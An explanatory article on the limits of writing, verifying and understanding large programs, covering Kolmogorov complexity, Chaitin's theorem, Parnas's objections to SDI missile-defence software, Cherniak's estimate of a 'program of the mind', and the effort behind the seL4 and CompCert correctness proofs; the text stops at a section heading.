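# Limits on the length and complexity of programs that people can write, check or understand

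## How program size is measured, and what it means to write, check and understand a program

A computer program is a finite text of instructions. People have finite time, memory and attention, so some programs may be too long for anyone to write, too laborious to check, or too intricate to understand. Computer scientists have argued for decades about such limits in large software projects, computer-generated proofs, and neural networks, whose inner procedures come from training rather than from a programmer. Many of the cases come from software engineering, while the theorems come from mathematical logic and algorithmic information theory, the study of how short a program that produces a given object can be.

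"Too big" can refer to the number of lines in a program, the information it has to contain, or the strain it puts on a reader's mind. It can also mean that nobody could write the program, that nobody could check it, or that nobody could understand it. Even a ten-line program can be too big in some of these senses but not in others.

### Writing, checking and understanding

Writing a program means producing code that performs the task. Checking it means establishing that it does what it should on every input. Understanding it means knowing why it works, well enough to predict the effect of a change. The routine below sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. It is a Python version of the insertion sort in *Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations.

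```
def insert(x, items):
    if items == []:
        return [x]
    if x <= items[0]:
        return [x] + items
    return [items[0]] + insert(x, items[1:])

def sort(items):
    if items == []:
        return []
    return insert(items[0], sort(items[1:]))
```

The function `insert` moves along a sorted list until it reaches the right place for x. The function `sort` sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first item.

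One way to check the routine is to run it on every possible input. The routine only compares items, so only their order affects how it runs. Ten different items have 3,628,800 possible orders, which an ordinary computer can test quickly. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and testing them all at a billion runs per second would take 77 years and still leave lists of twenty-one items untested.

A proof by induction covers lists of every length. Suppose `insert` receives x and a list in order. If the list is empty, the result is a single item. If x is no larger than the first item, x goes to the front, and the result is in order. Otherwise the first item stays where it is and `insert` puts x into the rest of the list, which is one item shorter. If `insert` works on shorter lists, the rest is still in order once x is added, and everything in it is at least as large as the first item. So `insert`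 works at every length. The same step from shorter to longer lists then shows that `sort` works too, and neither function drops or duplicates an item.

Doing this in full mathematical detail is called formal verification, and it needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do. For sorting, the specification requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain exactly the items of the input. Both requirements are necessary, because a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and a routine that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the second.

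A proof checker is a small program that tests whether each step of a formal proof is valid. Gregory Chaitin, in *The Berry Paradox*, a 1993 lecture, traces the idea to the mathematician David Hilbert, who wanted rules so clear that a mechanical procedure could decide whether a claimed proof obeyed them. Someone who trusts the checker doesn't need to read the proof but must still read the specification. No proof can show that the specification is the right one, because it starts as an informal requirement in somebody's head. The partial remedy in *Sort* is to state the requirement in two different ways and prove them equivalent.

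That exercise also shows that the effort of checking a program depends on more than its length. "In order" can mean that each item is no larger than the next, or that any earlier item is no larger than any later one. The two definitions are equivalent, but the proof is significantly harder with the second. The way the data are stored in memory also matters. Jean-Christophe Filliâtre's *Insertion sort (arrays)* gives a machine-checked version that shifts items within a fixed block of memory, and reports that it is harder to verify than some faster sorting algorithms. During the shifting, the block temporarily does not hold all the original items, and the proof has to keep track of the one being moved.

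A proof also covers only the machine that its author had in mind. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a bug in a binary search, which finds an entry in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the range. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved the program correct in a textbook and then tested it, but the bug went unnoticed for two decades. The program finds the midpoint of the range by adding the two ends and dividing by two. Bentley's reasoning holds for ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. But with a list of 2³⁰ items (roughly a billion) or more, the sum can exceed the largest integer the program can store and turn negative.

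Bloch also remembers Bentley asking a class of new doctoral students to write a binary search. Most of the attempts were broken, although the students presumably understood the idea. More rarely, someone writes a correct program without knowing that it is correct. In *Is this the simplest (and most surprising) sorting algorithm ever?*, Stanley Fung (2021) recounts making up deliberately wrong sorting algorithms and hitting on a four-line one that works. Two loops run i and j through every position in the list, and the program swaps the items at i and j whenever the item at i is smaller. The comparison looks backwards, and Fung was shocked by what the loops did.

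Fung then proved the algorithm correct by induction: after pass i of the outer loop, the first i items are in order and the i-th is the largest in the whole list. Fung also explained how it works. The first pass brings the largest item to the front, and each later pass inserts one more item into its place. Most of the remaining comparisons have no effect, and deleting the unnecessary passes left a slow insertion sort. A proof checker could have certified the original four lines without anyone noticing that they were essentially an insertion sort.

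### Measures of size

Program length is the size of a program as written, in lines of source code or in bits. It is easy to count, but a clumsy programmer can inflate it by spreading a routine over more lines than it needs. In *Structured programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra distinguished "intrinsically large" programs, whose size comes from the complexity of their task, from programs that had grown large for accidental reasons such as inadequate equipment.

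Kolmogorov complexity turns that intuition into a definition. Fix a reference machine U, a computer that takes a string of bits as its program and prints another string as output. The complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x:

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

The complexity of a function is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. Running time does not affect this measure, so a hundred-bit program is still a hundred bits long even if it takes longer than the age of the universe to run.

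The measure often differs from how complex something looks. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* explains that a string of a million 1s is about as complex as the number 1,000,000, because a program only needs to encode that number and count up to it. The Mandelbrot set, a fractal that shows new detail at every magnification, has very low complexity because it comes from a very simple rule.

The number does depend on U, but only within limits. Let V be another machine, and write a program for U that imitates V. If that program is c bits long, then putting it in front of any V-program gives a U-program for the same output, so

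K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

for every x, with the same c throughout. Alexander Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the trick to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own unpacking program. For very long strings the constant hardly matters. For short ones it can swamp everything else, and a statement such as "this routine has a complexity of 300 bits" means little until somebody names the machine.

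Conceptual size, unlike the previous two measures, is meant to capture the reader's effort. It is roughly how many thoughts a person must hold at once to come to understand a system. To follow `insert`, a reader must keep in mind an ordered list, its first item, and the new item x. To follow `sort`, the reader must know what `insert` does but not how it works. Dividing a program well into parts keeps its conceptual size low even when the program is long, while Fung's four lines show that a short program can still puzzle an expert. Conceptual size is an informal measure, with no unit and no agreed way to calculate it, so it cannot be used in theorems as Kolmogorov complexity can.

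### Counting short programs

There are 2 bit strings of length one, 4 of length two, and 2ⁿ of length n. Including the empty string, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 strings of at most n bits, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most that length. Each program prints at most one output, so on any machine, fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ objects can have a complexity of n bits or less.

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of a million bits, and far too few programs much shorter than that to produce them all. Shen calculates that under 1% of the strings of any given length have a program more than seven bits shorter than the string. Almost every long string is therefore incompressible or nearly so.

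The same counting argument applies to tasks. A rule that answers yes or no to each 30-bit input can be written as a table with 2³⁰ entries, about a billion bits, and for almost all such rules no program is appreciably shorter than the table. But people do not choose their tasks at random. Sorting, for example, has infinitely many possible inputs and a ten-line program. The counting argument proves that tasks with only long programs exist in overwhelming numbers, but it does not prove that they include any task somebody wants done.

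### Chaitin's theorem

Closing that gap would mean proving that a particular object has no short program. Proving that an object has a short program is easy in principle, because we only need to produce one. But a theorem of Chaitin's limits proofs that no short program exists. It applies to formal systems, which consist of axioms, rules of inference and a mechanical procedure for checking proofs. For any formal system whose theorems are true and which can express claims about complexity, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any specific string x. By the counting argument, all but finitely many strings satisfy that inequality.

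The proof grows out of the Berry paradox, which Bertrand Russell published and credited to G. G. Berry. Consider the first positive integer that no phrase of under a billion words can specify. The sentence just given specifies it in far fewer. Chaitin replaced phrases with computer programs, and "cannot" with "provably cannot":

1. Suppose that the system contains proofs of "K(x) > N" for arbitrarily large N.
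2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of size, runs the proof checker on each, stops at the first valid proof that some string x has complexity above N, and prints that x.
3. This program consists of the checker and the search, which take some fixed number of bits c, and the number N, which takes about log₂ N bits.
4. For large N, c + log₂ N is much smaller than N. A program shorter than N bits has printed x, although the system contains a proof that no such program exists. The system has a false theorem, contrary to assumption.

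If the checker and the search took 10,000 bits, the contradiction would appear at an N only slightly above 10,000. The program prints whichever complex string turns up first in the list of proofs, which, as *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) notes, does not have to be the smallest. If it had to be the smallest, the search could not be carried out, because no program can compute K in general.

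Estimates of L vary with the system and the machine. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) supposes for illustration that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has a complexity of 5,000 bits. Almost all 6,000-bit strings would then be more complex than ZFC, but ZFC could not prove this for any of them. Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics* carries out the construction in a working programming language and obtains a bound less than 5,000 bits above the complexity of the formal system. Shen puts L below roughly 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system and machine. He gives the example of a string recording a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, though neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

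Chaitin also applies the theorem to programs. He calls a program elegant if no smaller one produces the same output, and proving that an N-bit program is elegant takes about N bits of axioms. The theorem limits proofs that something has no short program, not proofs of correctness, so a program of ten million bits can still have an ordinary proof that it meets its specification.

### Two forms of argument

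Arguments that a program lies beyond human reach mostly take one of two forms. The minimal-program argument is about the task:

- M1. The task has a specification, so that any given program either performs it or does not.
- M2. Every program that performs the task is at least L bits long.
- M3. People cannot write, or cannot understand, a program longer than H bits.
- M4. L is greater than H.
- Conclusion: people cannot write, or cannot understand, any program for the task.

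Chaitin's theorem is a problem for premise M2, the lower bound on length, because above a certain size nobody can prove the bound for a specific string. A theorem about a whole family of tasks can still establish it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg proved such a theorem for programs that predict sequences.

M3, the human ceiling, is weaker than it looks. A program that stores a million coin tosses and prints them is almost certainly close to incompressible, yet anyone patient enough can write it, and it is easy to see why it works. The difficulty of understanding a program depends on something closer to its conceptual size than to its length in bits, so anyone arguing from a lower bound in bits must also explain why those bits should be hard to think about.

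The bounded-effort argument starts from people's time:

- B1. People can give at most A hours to writing or checking the program.
- B2. By known methods, doing so to the required standard takes E hours, and E is greater than A.
- B3. No better method, such as a clearer structure, a proof in place of tests or a machine that does part of the work, would bring the effort down to A.
- Conclusion: people will not write or check the program to that standard.

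Dijkstra gave an early example in *On the reliability of programs*. His university had a computer that multiplied 27-bit numbers, so there were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications. Trying each of them once, at 2¹⁴ per second, would take about 30,000 years. B1 and B2 hold for that test, but B3 fails, because an engineer can look inside the multiplier and reason that if certain cases work, the others must too. Dijkstra concluded that programmers should write only "intellectually manageable programs", whose structure keeps such reasoning short.

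He did not think size was harmless, either. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the whole program is correct with probability pᴺ. If p is 99.9%, a program with a thousand components has a 37% chance of being correct, and one with ten thousand has a chance of about one in 22,000. Each component therefore needs more care as the number of components grows, and E rises too.

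The two conclusions also differ in how long they hold. M2 covers every program for the task, including those nobody has thought of, so better methods would not overturn a sound minimal-program argument unless they raised the human ceiling H. A bounded-effort conclusion may no longer hold if somebody finds a shorter proof or builds a better checker.

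## Missile-defence software and the program of the human mind

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Planners of the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), envisioned a shield of sensors and weapons controlled by computers. The software would have to detect an attack, calculate the missiles' paths, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and judge whether each shot had hit. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak wrote in his 1988 article *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* that accepted estimates of its length ran up to about 10 million lines.

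The SDI office invited nine scientists to advise, at $1,000 a day, on the computing, according to the New York Times report *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (Mohr, 1985). One of them, David Parnas, had worked for more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. He attended the panel's first meeting and resigned on 28 June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), published later that year, contains the eight short essays that had accompanied his resignation letter. He argued that nobody would ever have good grounds for trusting this system, though he did not object to weapons work in general.

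### Why Parnas would not trust the software

Most of Parnas's reasons concern the kind of war the software is meant for, and would apply to a much shorter program too. Engineers test every large military system under realistic conditions before they rely on it, and bugs still turn up in battle. A missile shield would get its first realistic test in a nuclear war. Programmers also repair military software in the field. Parnas mentions programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which leaves no time for such repairs.

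Software that aims weapons depends on assumptions about its targets, but the programmers would not know what those targets would be like, because an enemy could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. The attack might also destroy part of the computer network, and missile defence met none of the conditions under which Parnas had seen software cope with damage. In those cases, failures were rare, independent and predictable from experience, and the system had spare capacity and could tolerate a missed deadline.

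Commander James Offutt of the SDI office told Mohr that computer simulation would make realistic testing possible. Simulation allows far more trial attacks than any exercise could, but the people who build the simulator have to guess the enemy's decoys and tactics, just as the programmers do. If both groups make the same wrong guess, the software will still pass its tests.

In a bridge or an engine, small changes in the input produce small changes in the output, so engineers can test some cases and trust the ones in between. Programs lack this continuity, because a single changed bit can send a program down another branch. Programs and computer hardware both have an enormous number of states, but hardware consists largely of copies of small circuits, and engineers can test one of those exhaustively. Software has little such repetition, so engineers can't test it the same way.

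The standard remedy is to divide a program into modules, each of which hides its inner workings from the others. Parnas, a leading advocate of this method, agreed that a programmer can analyse a small module completely. The surprises come from the way modules interact. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to show what the method could do by building a second version of an existing real-time program. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. He concluded that good methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that designers find the right modules only after building similar systems. His team had trouble even designing a module to hide the mathematical model of the earth's shape, because nobody had done it before.

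Parnas did not expect mathematical proof to show that the SDI software was correct. The proved programs he had seen were all "well under 500 lines" and performed well-defined mathematical tasks, while the SDI software might be 20,000 times as long. The lack of a specification was a bigger problem than size, and nobody could write a trustworthy one without knowing what the enemy would do. Without a specification, Parnas said, he would not know what a proof meant even if somebody gave him one.

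This makes Parnas's case an unusual bounded-effort argument. Faster proof methods would make it easier to check the software against a specification, but they would not tell anyone how Soviet decoys behave. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that no law of computer science prevents even the most complex programs from being verified. Parnas could have agreed, since he did not appeal to any such law. Bowyer (2002) describes him as arguing that the software was impossible in principle, but Parnas wrote, more narrowly, that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect the next 20 years of research to change that.

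*SDI* (1988), a report Congress requested from its Office of Technology Assessment, called dependable software for an advanced shield "a formidable challenge", mainly because realistic testing would be so difficult. This partly supports Parnas, but not independently, since he sat on the study's advisory panel. Both sides could cite the report's example of Safeguard, an earlier American missile-defence system. During tests, engineers found that they had prepared its software for the wrong set of faults. Because the design kept fault handling adjustable, they corrected this in a few weeks by changing perhaps 10% of the code, but they had needed the tests to discover the problem.

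### Counting the contents of a mind

Cherniak applied the same worry to a much larger program, the human mind. Many cognitive scientists of the time treated the mind as a set of rules and representations, in effect a program running on the brain. Cherniak pointed out that such a program is a text and must have a length, and he tried to estimate that length by counting what an adult knows.

| Part of the mind | Elements | Basis for the number |
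| --- | --- | --- |
| Words and concepts | 100,000 | A 50,000-entry dictionary, and as much again for an inner language of thought |
| General knowledge | 100,000 | As many entries as the two dictionaries together |
| Personal memories | 2,000,000 | One a minute for 70 years, minus a third for dreamless sleep and nine-tenths for forgetting |
| Goals | 100,000 | The same size as general knowledge |
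| Visual patterns | 200,000 | Chinese characters, chess positions, faces and places |
| Patterns for the other senses | 200,000 | The same as vision |
| Movements | 200,000 | The same as vision |

The total is 2.9 million, which Cherniak rounds to 3 million, and he works with a range of 1 to 10 million. He checks whether the brain has room for 10 million elements. The cerebral cortex has about 10 billion neurons with perhaps 5,000 connections each, or 5 × 10¹³ connections. If a fifth of them store these elements, each element gets a million connections. At one bit per connection, that is enough for about 60 typed pages per element. So the elements would fit, but this is no evidence that there are 10 million of them, or 3 million.

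Cherniak converts elements to lines of code by supposing that each element takes 100 statements. Ten million elements then make a program of a billion lines, 100 times as long as the missile-defence software. The central estimate of 3 million elements gives 300 million lines, 30 times as long. He does not derive the figure of 100 statements, and he calls the whole exercise crude.

More than two-thirds of the elements in the count are personal memories, which look more like data than instructions. Cherniak deliberately sets that distinction aside, but he also explains that a computer disk is far easier to test than a program of the same size, because its parts are nearly independent and a tester can sample them. If the two million memories are as independent as entries on a disk, they add a great deal of length but little difficulty. How much difficulty they add therefore depends on how closely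 the parts of a mind are connected.

### Four obstacles to checking

Cherniak expects a complete program of the mind to be huge, branching, quick-and-dirty and inelegant. He thinks these properties together would prevent anyone from establishing that it was the right program.

The argument from size relies on error rates. Cherniak cites a range of studies in which software still contained about one bug per 100 statements after proper testing. At that rate, the missile-defence program would have 100,000 bugs and a billion-line program would have 10 million. Corrections don't reliably reduce the number of bugs, because they are more error-prone than the original code.

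By branching, he means that the ways of getting from one state to another multiply. His illustration is a person who wants to make sure that their beliefs are consistent. Suppose that the beliefs are built from n independent propositions, each of them true or false. A truth table lists every combination on a separate line, so it has 2ⁿ lines, and the beliefs are consistent if all of them come out true on at least one line. Cherniak imagines an ideal computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton:

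- A proton is about 10⁻¹³ cm across and light travels 3.0 × 10¹⁰ cm per second, so the computer checks 3.0 × 10²³ lines per second.
- Cherniak takes the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
- The computer could therefore have checked 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines since the big bang.
- A table for 137 propositions has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, and a table for 138 has 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

So 138 propositions are too many. With the current estimate of about 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe, 137 are too many as well. (Cherniak's article gives a time per line that is nearly nine times too long, but his total uses roughly the right rate.)

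The calculation rules out only one method, checking every line of the truth table. If the beliefs are simply 138 unrelated statements, the line on which all of them are true shows that they are consistent. For the hardest sets of beliefs, no known method avoids exponential growth. Similarly, a program with 138 independent yes-or-no branches can have 2¹³⁸ paths, too many for anyone to run. Nobody can run the ten-line sorting routine on every list either, but it has a short proof. Branching makes exhaustive testing impossible, but whether people can still reason about the program depends on how well it divides into parts.

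Cherniak appeals to the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, who held that beliefs form a web in which a change in one place can require changes anywhere else. An error could spread in the same way, which would limit how far a program of the mind can be divided into separate modules. But he also observes that people fail to draw many of the consequences of their beliefs and keep some beliefs apart from others, which stops errors from spreading. Real minds may therefore be more modular than the ideal web, and this weakens the argument.

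A quick-and-dirty procedure gives up guaranteed correctness for speed. Cherniak thinks human reasoning must consist largely of such procedures, since methods like the truth table take too long. Quick-and-dirty procedures are hard to check because nobody can say exactly what they are supposed to do. Unlike a sorting routine, which is either right or wrong, a rule of thumb only has to be right often enough in the situations that matter, and somebody has to say which situations matter and how often they arise. Cherniak quotes Richard Karp, who studied how algorithms perform on typical problems, asking "How do you choose the probability distributions?"

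A program that models a particular kind of mind is even harder to test, because it should make the mistakes that people make. A tester who finds it reasoning badly cannot tell from that alone whether the program has a bug or is an accurate copy. This would be true even of a short program.

The remaining property is inelegance. Cherniak suspects that the mind is a patchwork of special-purpose rules, whereas the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted theories of the mind to rest on a few powerful principles. An inelegant program can still be correct, but showing this requires a separate argument for each part of the patchwork. When a few principles govern the whole program, one argument can cover many cases.

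Cherniak doubted that proofs could help at this scale. He repeated Parnas's remark about 500 lines and added that a proof of a large program would itself be too long to trust. A proof checker removes much of that second worry. Programs of thousands of lines have since been proved correct, though the proofs took years of skilled work. The program of a mind would still lack the specification that such a proof needs.

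### A lifetime of writing

A rough calculation shows how a billion lines compares with a programmer's working life. Suppose that someone finishes 50 lines of code a day, including design, testing and correction, for 220 days a year over 40 years:

50 × 220 × 40 = 440,000 lines

At 50 lines a day, a billion-line program would take about 2,270 careers to write, and the 10 million lines of the missile-defence software about 23. That rate may be too high. *Large Limits to Software Estimation* (Lewis, 2001) refers to studies in which programmers averaged only a few delivered lines a day. At five lines a day, the billion-line program would take 22,700 careers. To read it within one career, a person would have to read about 14,200 lines an hour, eight hours a day.

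So one person cannot write such a program, but a large organisation might. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, is an example of what many people can write together. *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines* (sk, mid-2026) reports that four counting tools found about 43.2 million lines in the latest development version. That is more than four times the top estimate for the missile-defence software, and about 98 careers' work at 50 lines a day. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reports that the kernel grows by around 400,000 lines every two months, so each release adds nearly a career's worth of code. At that pace, the kernel would take about 400 years to reach a billion lines.

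Linux is easier to work on than its length suggests. Leemhuis reports in *Linux breaks through the 40 million line mark* that more than half of the code consists of drivers, the modules that operate particular devices. Someone repairing a printer driver does not have to understand a network card driver. Dijkstra recommended this kind of structure, which keeps the conceptual size of each job far below the size of the whole.

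In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Frederick Brooks drew on his experience managing IBM's Operating System/360 to argue that large programming projects have different kinds of problems from small ones. Among 2,270 programmers there are about 2.6 million pairs who might need to agree on something. Dividing the program clearly into modules means that most pairs don't have to, but somebody must first find that division, and Parnas had found this hard to do for an unfamiliar task. In *Essence and Accidents of Software Engineering*, better known as *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks argued that the essential work of programming is fashioning complex conceptual constructs, and that representing them in code is accidental. Adding people to write code helps only with the accidental part. Even so, Brooks was more optimistic than Parnas about missile defence and thought that existing methods could produce the software.

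### Can anyone know the length in advance?

The career calculation assumes the figure of a billion lines. Lewis argued that nobody can feasibly determine the size of a program before it exists. He equated the true size of a programming task with its Kolmogorov complexity and considered three ways of finding it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every task. A table of every input and its output gives an upper limit on the length, but the limit is too large to be useful, since a function of two 32-bit whole numbers needs 2⁶⁴ entries. The remaining option is to search through all the shorter programs, but there are about 2⁸⁰⁰ texts of 100 bytes, far too many to examine, and some of the programs will keep running without any sign of whether they will ever stop.

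Lewis concluded that development time is unpredictable too, since it depends on size. He cited a study by Chris Kemerer that applied four estimation models to 15 completed projects. The errors ranged from 85% to more than 700% of the actual development time.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies to the shortest possible program, which programmers hardly ever write. Lewis reports that programs written in the same language to the same specification have differed in length by a factor of ten. Estimating how long a particular team's program will be is a different problem, and past projects can help with it. Lewis accepts this where a company rewrites a program it has written before. He also accepts that approximate estimates may be useful if people judge them by their record. His result rules out a general method that is always right, but people can still make good guesses about familiar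 kinds of program.

Cherniak's estimate of a billion lines is the riskiest kind of guess, because no one has written a program of the mind before. It also applies only to programs that model the mind as it is. Cherniak concedes that some other program, with a simpler structure than the human mind, might produce the full range of intelligent human behaviour. His estimate therefore cannot serve as premise M2 of a minimal-program argument, which needs a lower bound on every program for the task. He concludes that people could not fully understand or evaluate a program that models the mind, but he does not claim that they could never construct one.

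His own figures for DNA give some reason to take the simpler alternative seriously. The genetic instructions for a human brain must fit within the genome's 3 billion units. After allowing for repetition and for genes with other uses, he estimates that they would fill 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far fewer than he estimates for the missile-defence software. A text of that length, together with a body and decades of experience, produces an adult mind. Someone who wrote an equivalent program would have overcome the limit on writing, but writing it would not be enough to understand what it became after decades of experience.

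### Running software that nobody has proved

Large programs are widely used without correctness proofs. Parnas explained that companies release software once the rate at which they discover new errors has fallen to a level that managers accept, and users learn to avoid the errors that remain. The Office of Technology Assessment also described errors as normal in large programs, and noted that people who work closely with a program can often work around its known failures.

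The arrangement has drawbacks. Auditors at GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, found that military systems with millions of lines of software continued to have significant problems, with causes including poorly defined requirements and inadequate testing. A news item listed beside Linux Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* reported that a working method of exploiting a kernel flaw had become public before an official fix was available. Repairs can also damage a program's structure. The Office of Technology Assessment quoted Brooks's description of maintenance as "an entropy-increasing process" and counted at least five major rewrites of a Navy data system dating from the early 1960s.

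Linux shows that a program with tens of millions of lines can be useful, but it does not refute Parnas's argument about missile defence. He thought missile-defence software could not be trusted because nobody could watch it run in real use or correct it afterwards, whereas Linux's developers can do both.

A program of the mind would be closer to Linux in this respect. Cherniak acknowledges that testing one would not require a nuclear war, and that the result of a failure would be embarrassment for its researchers. They could run the program for years and correct its errors, though they would still have to decide which of its answers counted as errors.

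## The seL4 kernel and the cost of a full correctness proof

In 2009 a team in Sydney reported a proof that the operating-system kernel seL4 does what its specification requires. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, making it much smaller than Linux, which has no correctness proof. The proof covers more than 15 times as much code as any verified program Parnas had seen by 1985. The team also recorded its effort, so seL4 provides rare figures for the bounded-effort argument.

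A kernel has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one error in it can disrupt every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so its designers moved as much as they could, including nearly all device drivers, into ordinary programs outside it. The kernel itself passes messages between programs, shares out processor time and memory, and controls what each program may access.

### What the team proved

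*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the kernel at three levels. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. For example, it allows the kernel to choose any ready program to run next, or none. The executable specification adds a method, which is to search the queues in order of priority and let programs of equal priority take turns. The C code implements this method with pointers and arrays.

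Two refinement proofs connect the levels. Each shows that for every step the lower level can take, the upper level allows a matching step. Together they show that the C code never does anything the abstract specification rules out. The team also proved that the kernel cannot crash or enter an infinite loop, and that no malformed request from another program can subvert it.

Most of the work went into invariants, which are statements that must hold before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them. One is that if object x in memory refers to object y, then y must provide a way back to x, directly or indirectly. When the kernel deletes an object, it relies on this invariant to clean up everything that still refers to the object. Even for an invariant about one data structure, the team had to prove that the whole kernel preserves it, because code anywhere might accidentally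 overwrite that structure.

The 2009 proof covered the C code and assumed that the compiler translated it correctly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports a further proof that the machine code matches the C, which removes that assumption. It also reports proofs that no program can change data without permission (integrity) or read data without permission (confidentiality). The proofs still assume that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the management of the processor's caches are correct.

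### What it cost

According to the 2009 paper, the team wrote its proofs in Isabelle, a program that helps people construct formal proofs and checks every step.

| Piece of work | Lines | Effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Prototype from which a tool generated the executable specification | 5,700 | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
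| Proof linking the two specifications | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
| Proof linking the executable specification and the C code | 55,000 | under 3 person-years |
| Proof tools, libraries and generated proofs | about 35,000 | 9 person-years |

People often quote the totals of 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of the seL4 designer Gernot Heiser, objects that these include machine-generated proofs and libraries that other projects can reuse. The proof of this particular kernel took 165,000 hand-written lines and 11 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, because the proof leaves out the start-up code. At 220 working days a year, that gives:

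165,000 ÷ 7,500 = 22 lines of proof per line of C

(11 × 220) ÷ 7,500 = 0.32 person-days per line of C

Including the tools raises the second figure to 0.59. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took five times as much work.

Verification found 144 defects in the C code, about one for every 60 lines, in addition to the 16 already found through student projects and work on a version for another processor. That is a higher rate than the one bug per 100 statements Cherniak cited for properly tested software, though seL4 had not yet been tested that much. Many of the defects were typos or misreadings of the executable specification. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero. The earlier proof linking the two specifications had already exposed the flaws in the algorithms.

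Later changes can also require a lot of work. A new system call that bundled a few existing ones took a day to design and write, and less than a week to prove. But adding a new kind of single-use permission, which affected less than 5% of the code, broke invariants across the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

### How proofs grow with programs

*Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) examines how the length of a proof depends on the size of the statement it proves. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives the details. The data are 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) with more than 215,000 lines of proof, from four parts of the seL4 project and two other software proofs. The size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly.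 The length of a proof is its number of lines, including the proofs of the lemmas it uses.

Proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. The raw fit was poor in places, because people often state a lemma in more specific terms than its proof needs. Once Matichuk removed definitions that the proof never used, the curves accounted for between 69% and 94% of the variation in proof size. The best fit came from the invariants of seL4's abstract specification, where a statement of size s needs about

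0.04325 s² − 4.399 s + 100.4

lines. The main theorem there has a size of 949. The curve gives about 34,900 lines, and the real proof has 32,214. For a statement ten times as large the curve gives 3.85 million lines, 110 times as many.

We should expect this because larger programs usually have both more lines and more properties that every line must preserve. With k lines and n such properties, somebody has to check n × k combinations.

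Two more findings are needed to get from statements to whole programs. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) report that the length of seL4's specification grows in proportion to its code, and that effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Together, these results suggest that a program ten times as large as seL4 would take 100 times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years.

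That figure is uncertain because the three studies measured different things and the curve compares lemmas within a project, not projects of different sizes. Nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until it is finished, so the better-fitting version of the curve cannot be used to estimate in advance how much work a proof will take. In a wider collection of about 200 Isabelle developments, the relationship held well for only about 50, although software proofs were prominent among those.

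The effort of a proof also depends heavily on the program's structure. If effort grows with the square of size, each of k equal and independent parts takes 1/k² of the effort for the whole, so all of them together take 1/k. By this reckoning, which microkerneldude calls vastly over-simplified, 75,000 lines of code split into ten independent parts the size of seL4 would take 110 person-years instead of 1,100. The 10 million lines of the missile-defence software would take about 15,000 person-years if the code divides into independent kernel-sized parts, and nearly 20 million if everything depends on everything else.

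Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 itself. He describes a microkernel as what is left after its designers have taken out the easy parts, with almost everything in it connected to everything else.

A compiler is easier to divide than a kernel. CompCert, a verified C compiler, translates a program through a series of intermediate languages, and each translation has its own proof. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Xavier Leroy (2009) reported about 42,000 lines and three person-years of work. Roughly 14% of the lines were the compiler's own algorithms and 76% were the correctness proof. Each line of the compiler therefore required five to six lines of proof and about 0.11 person-days of work, a third of the time per line for seL4. The comparison is rough, because Leroy wrote the algorithms in the proof assistant's own language, which is easier to reason about than C.

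In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang and colleagues (2011) independently tested a range of compilers, including CompCert, on randomly generated programs and found errors in every one. The wrong translations they found in CompCert came from parts that the proof did not cover.

### Proofs that nobody reads

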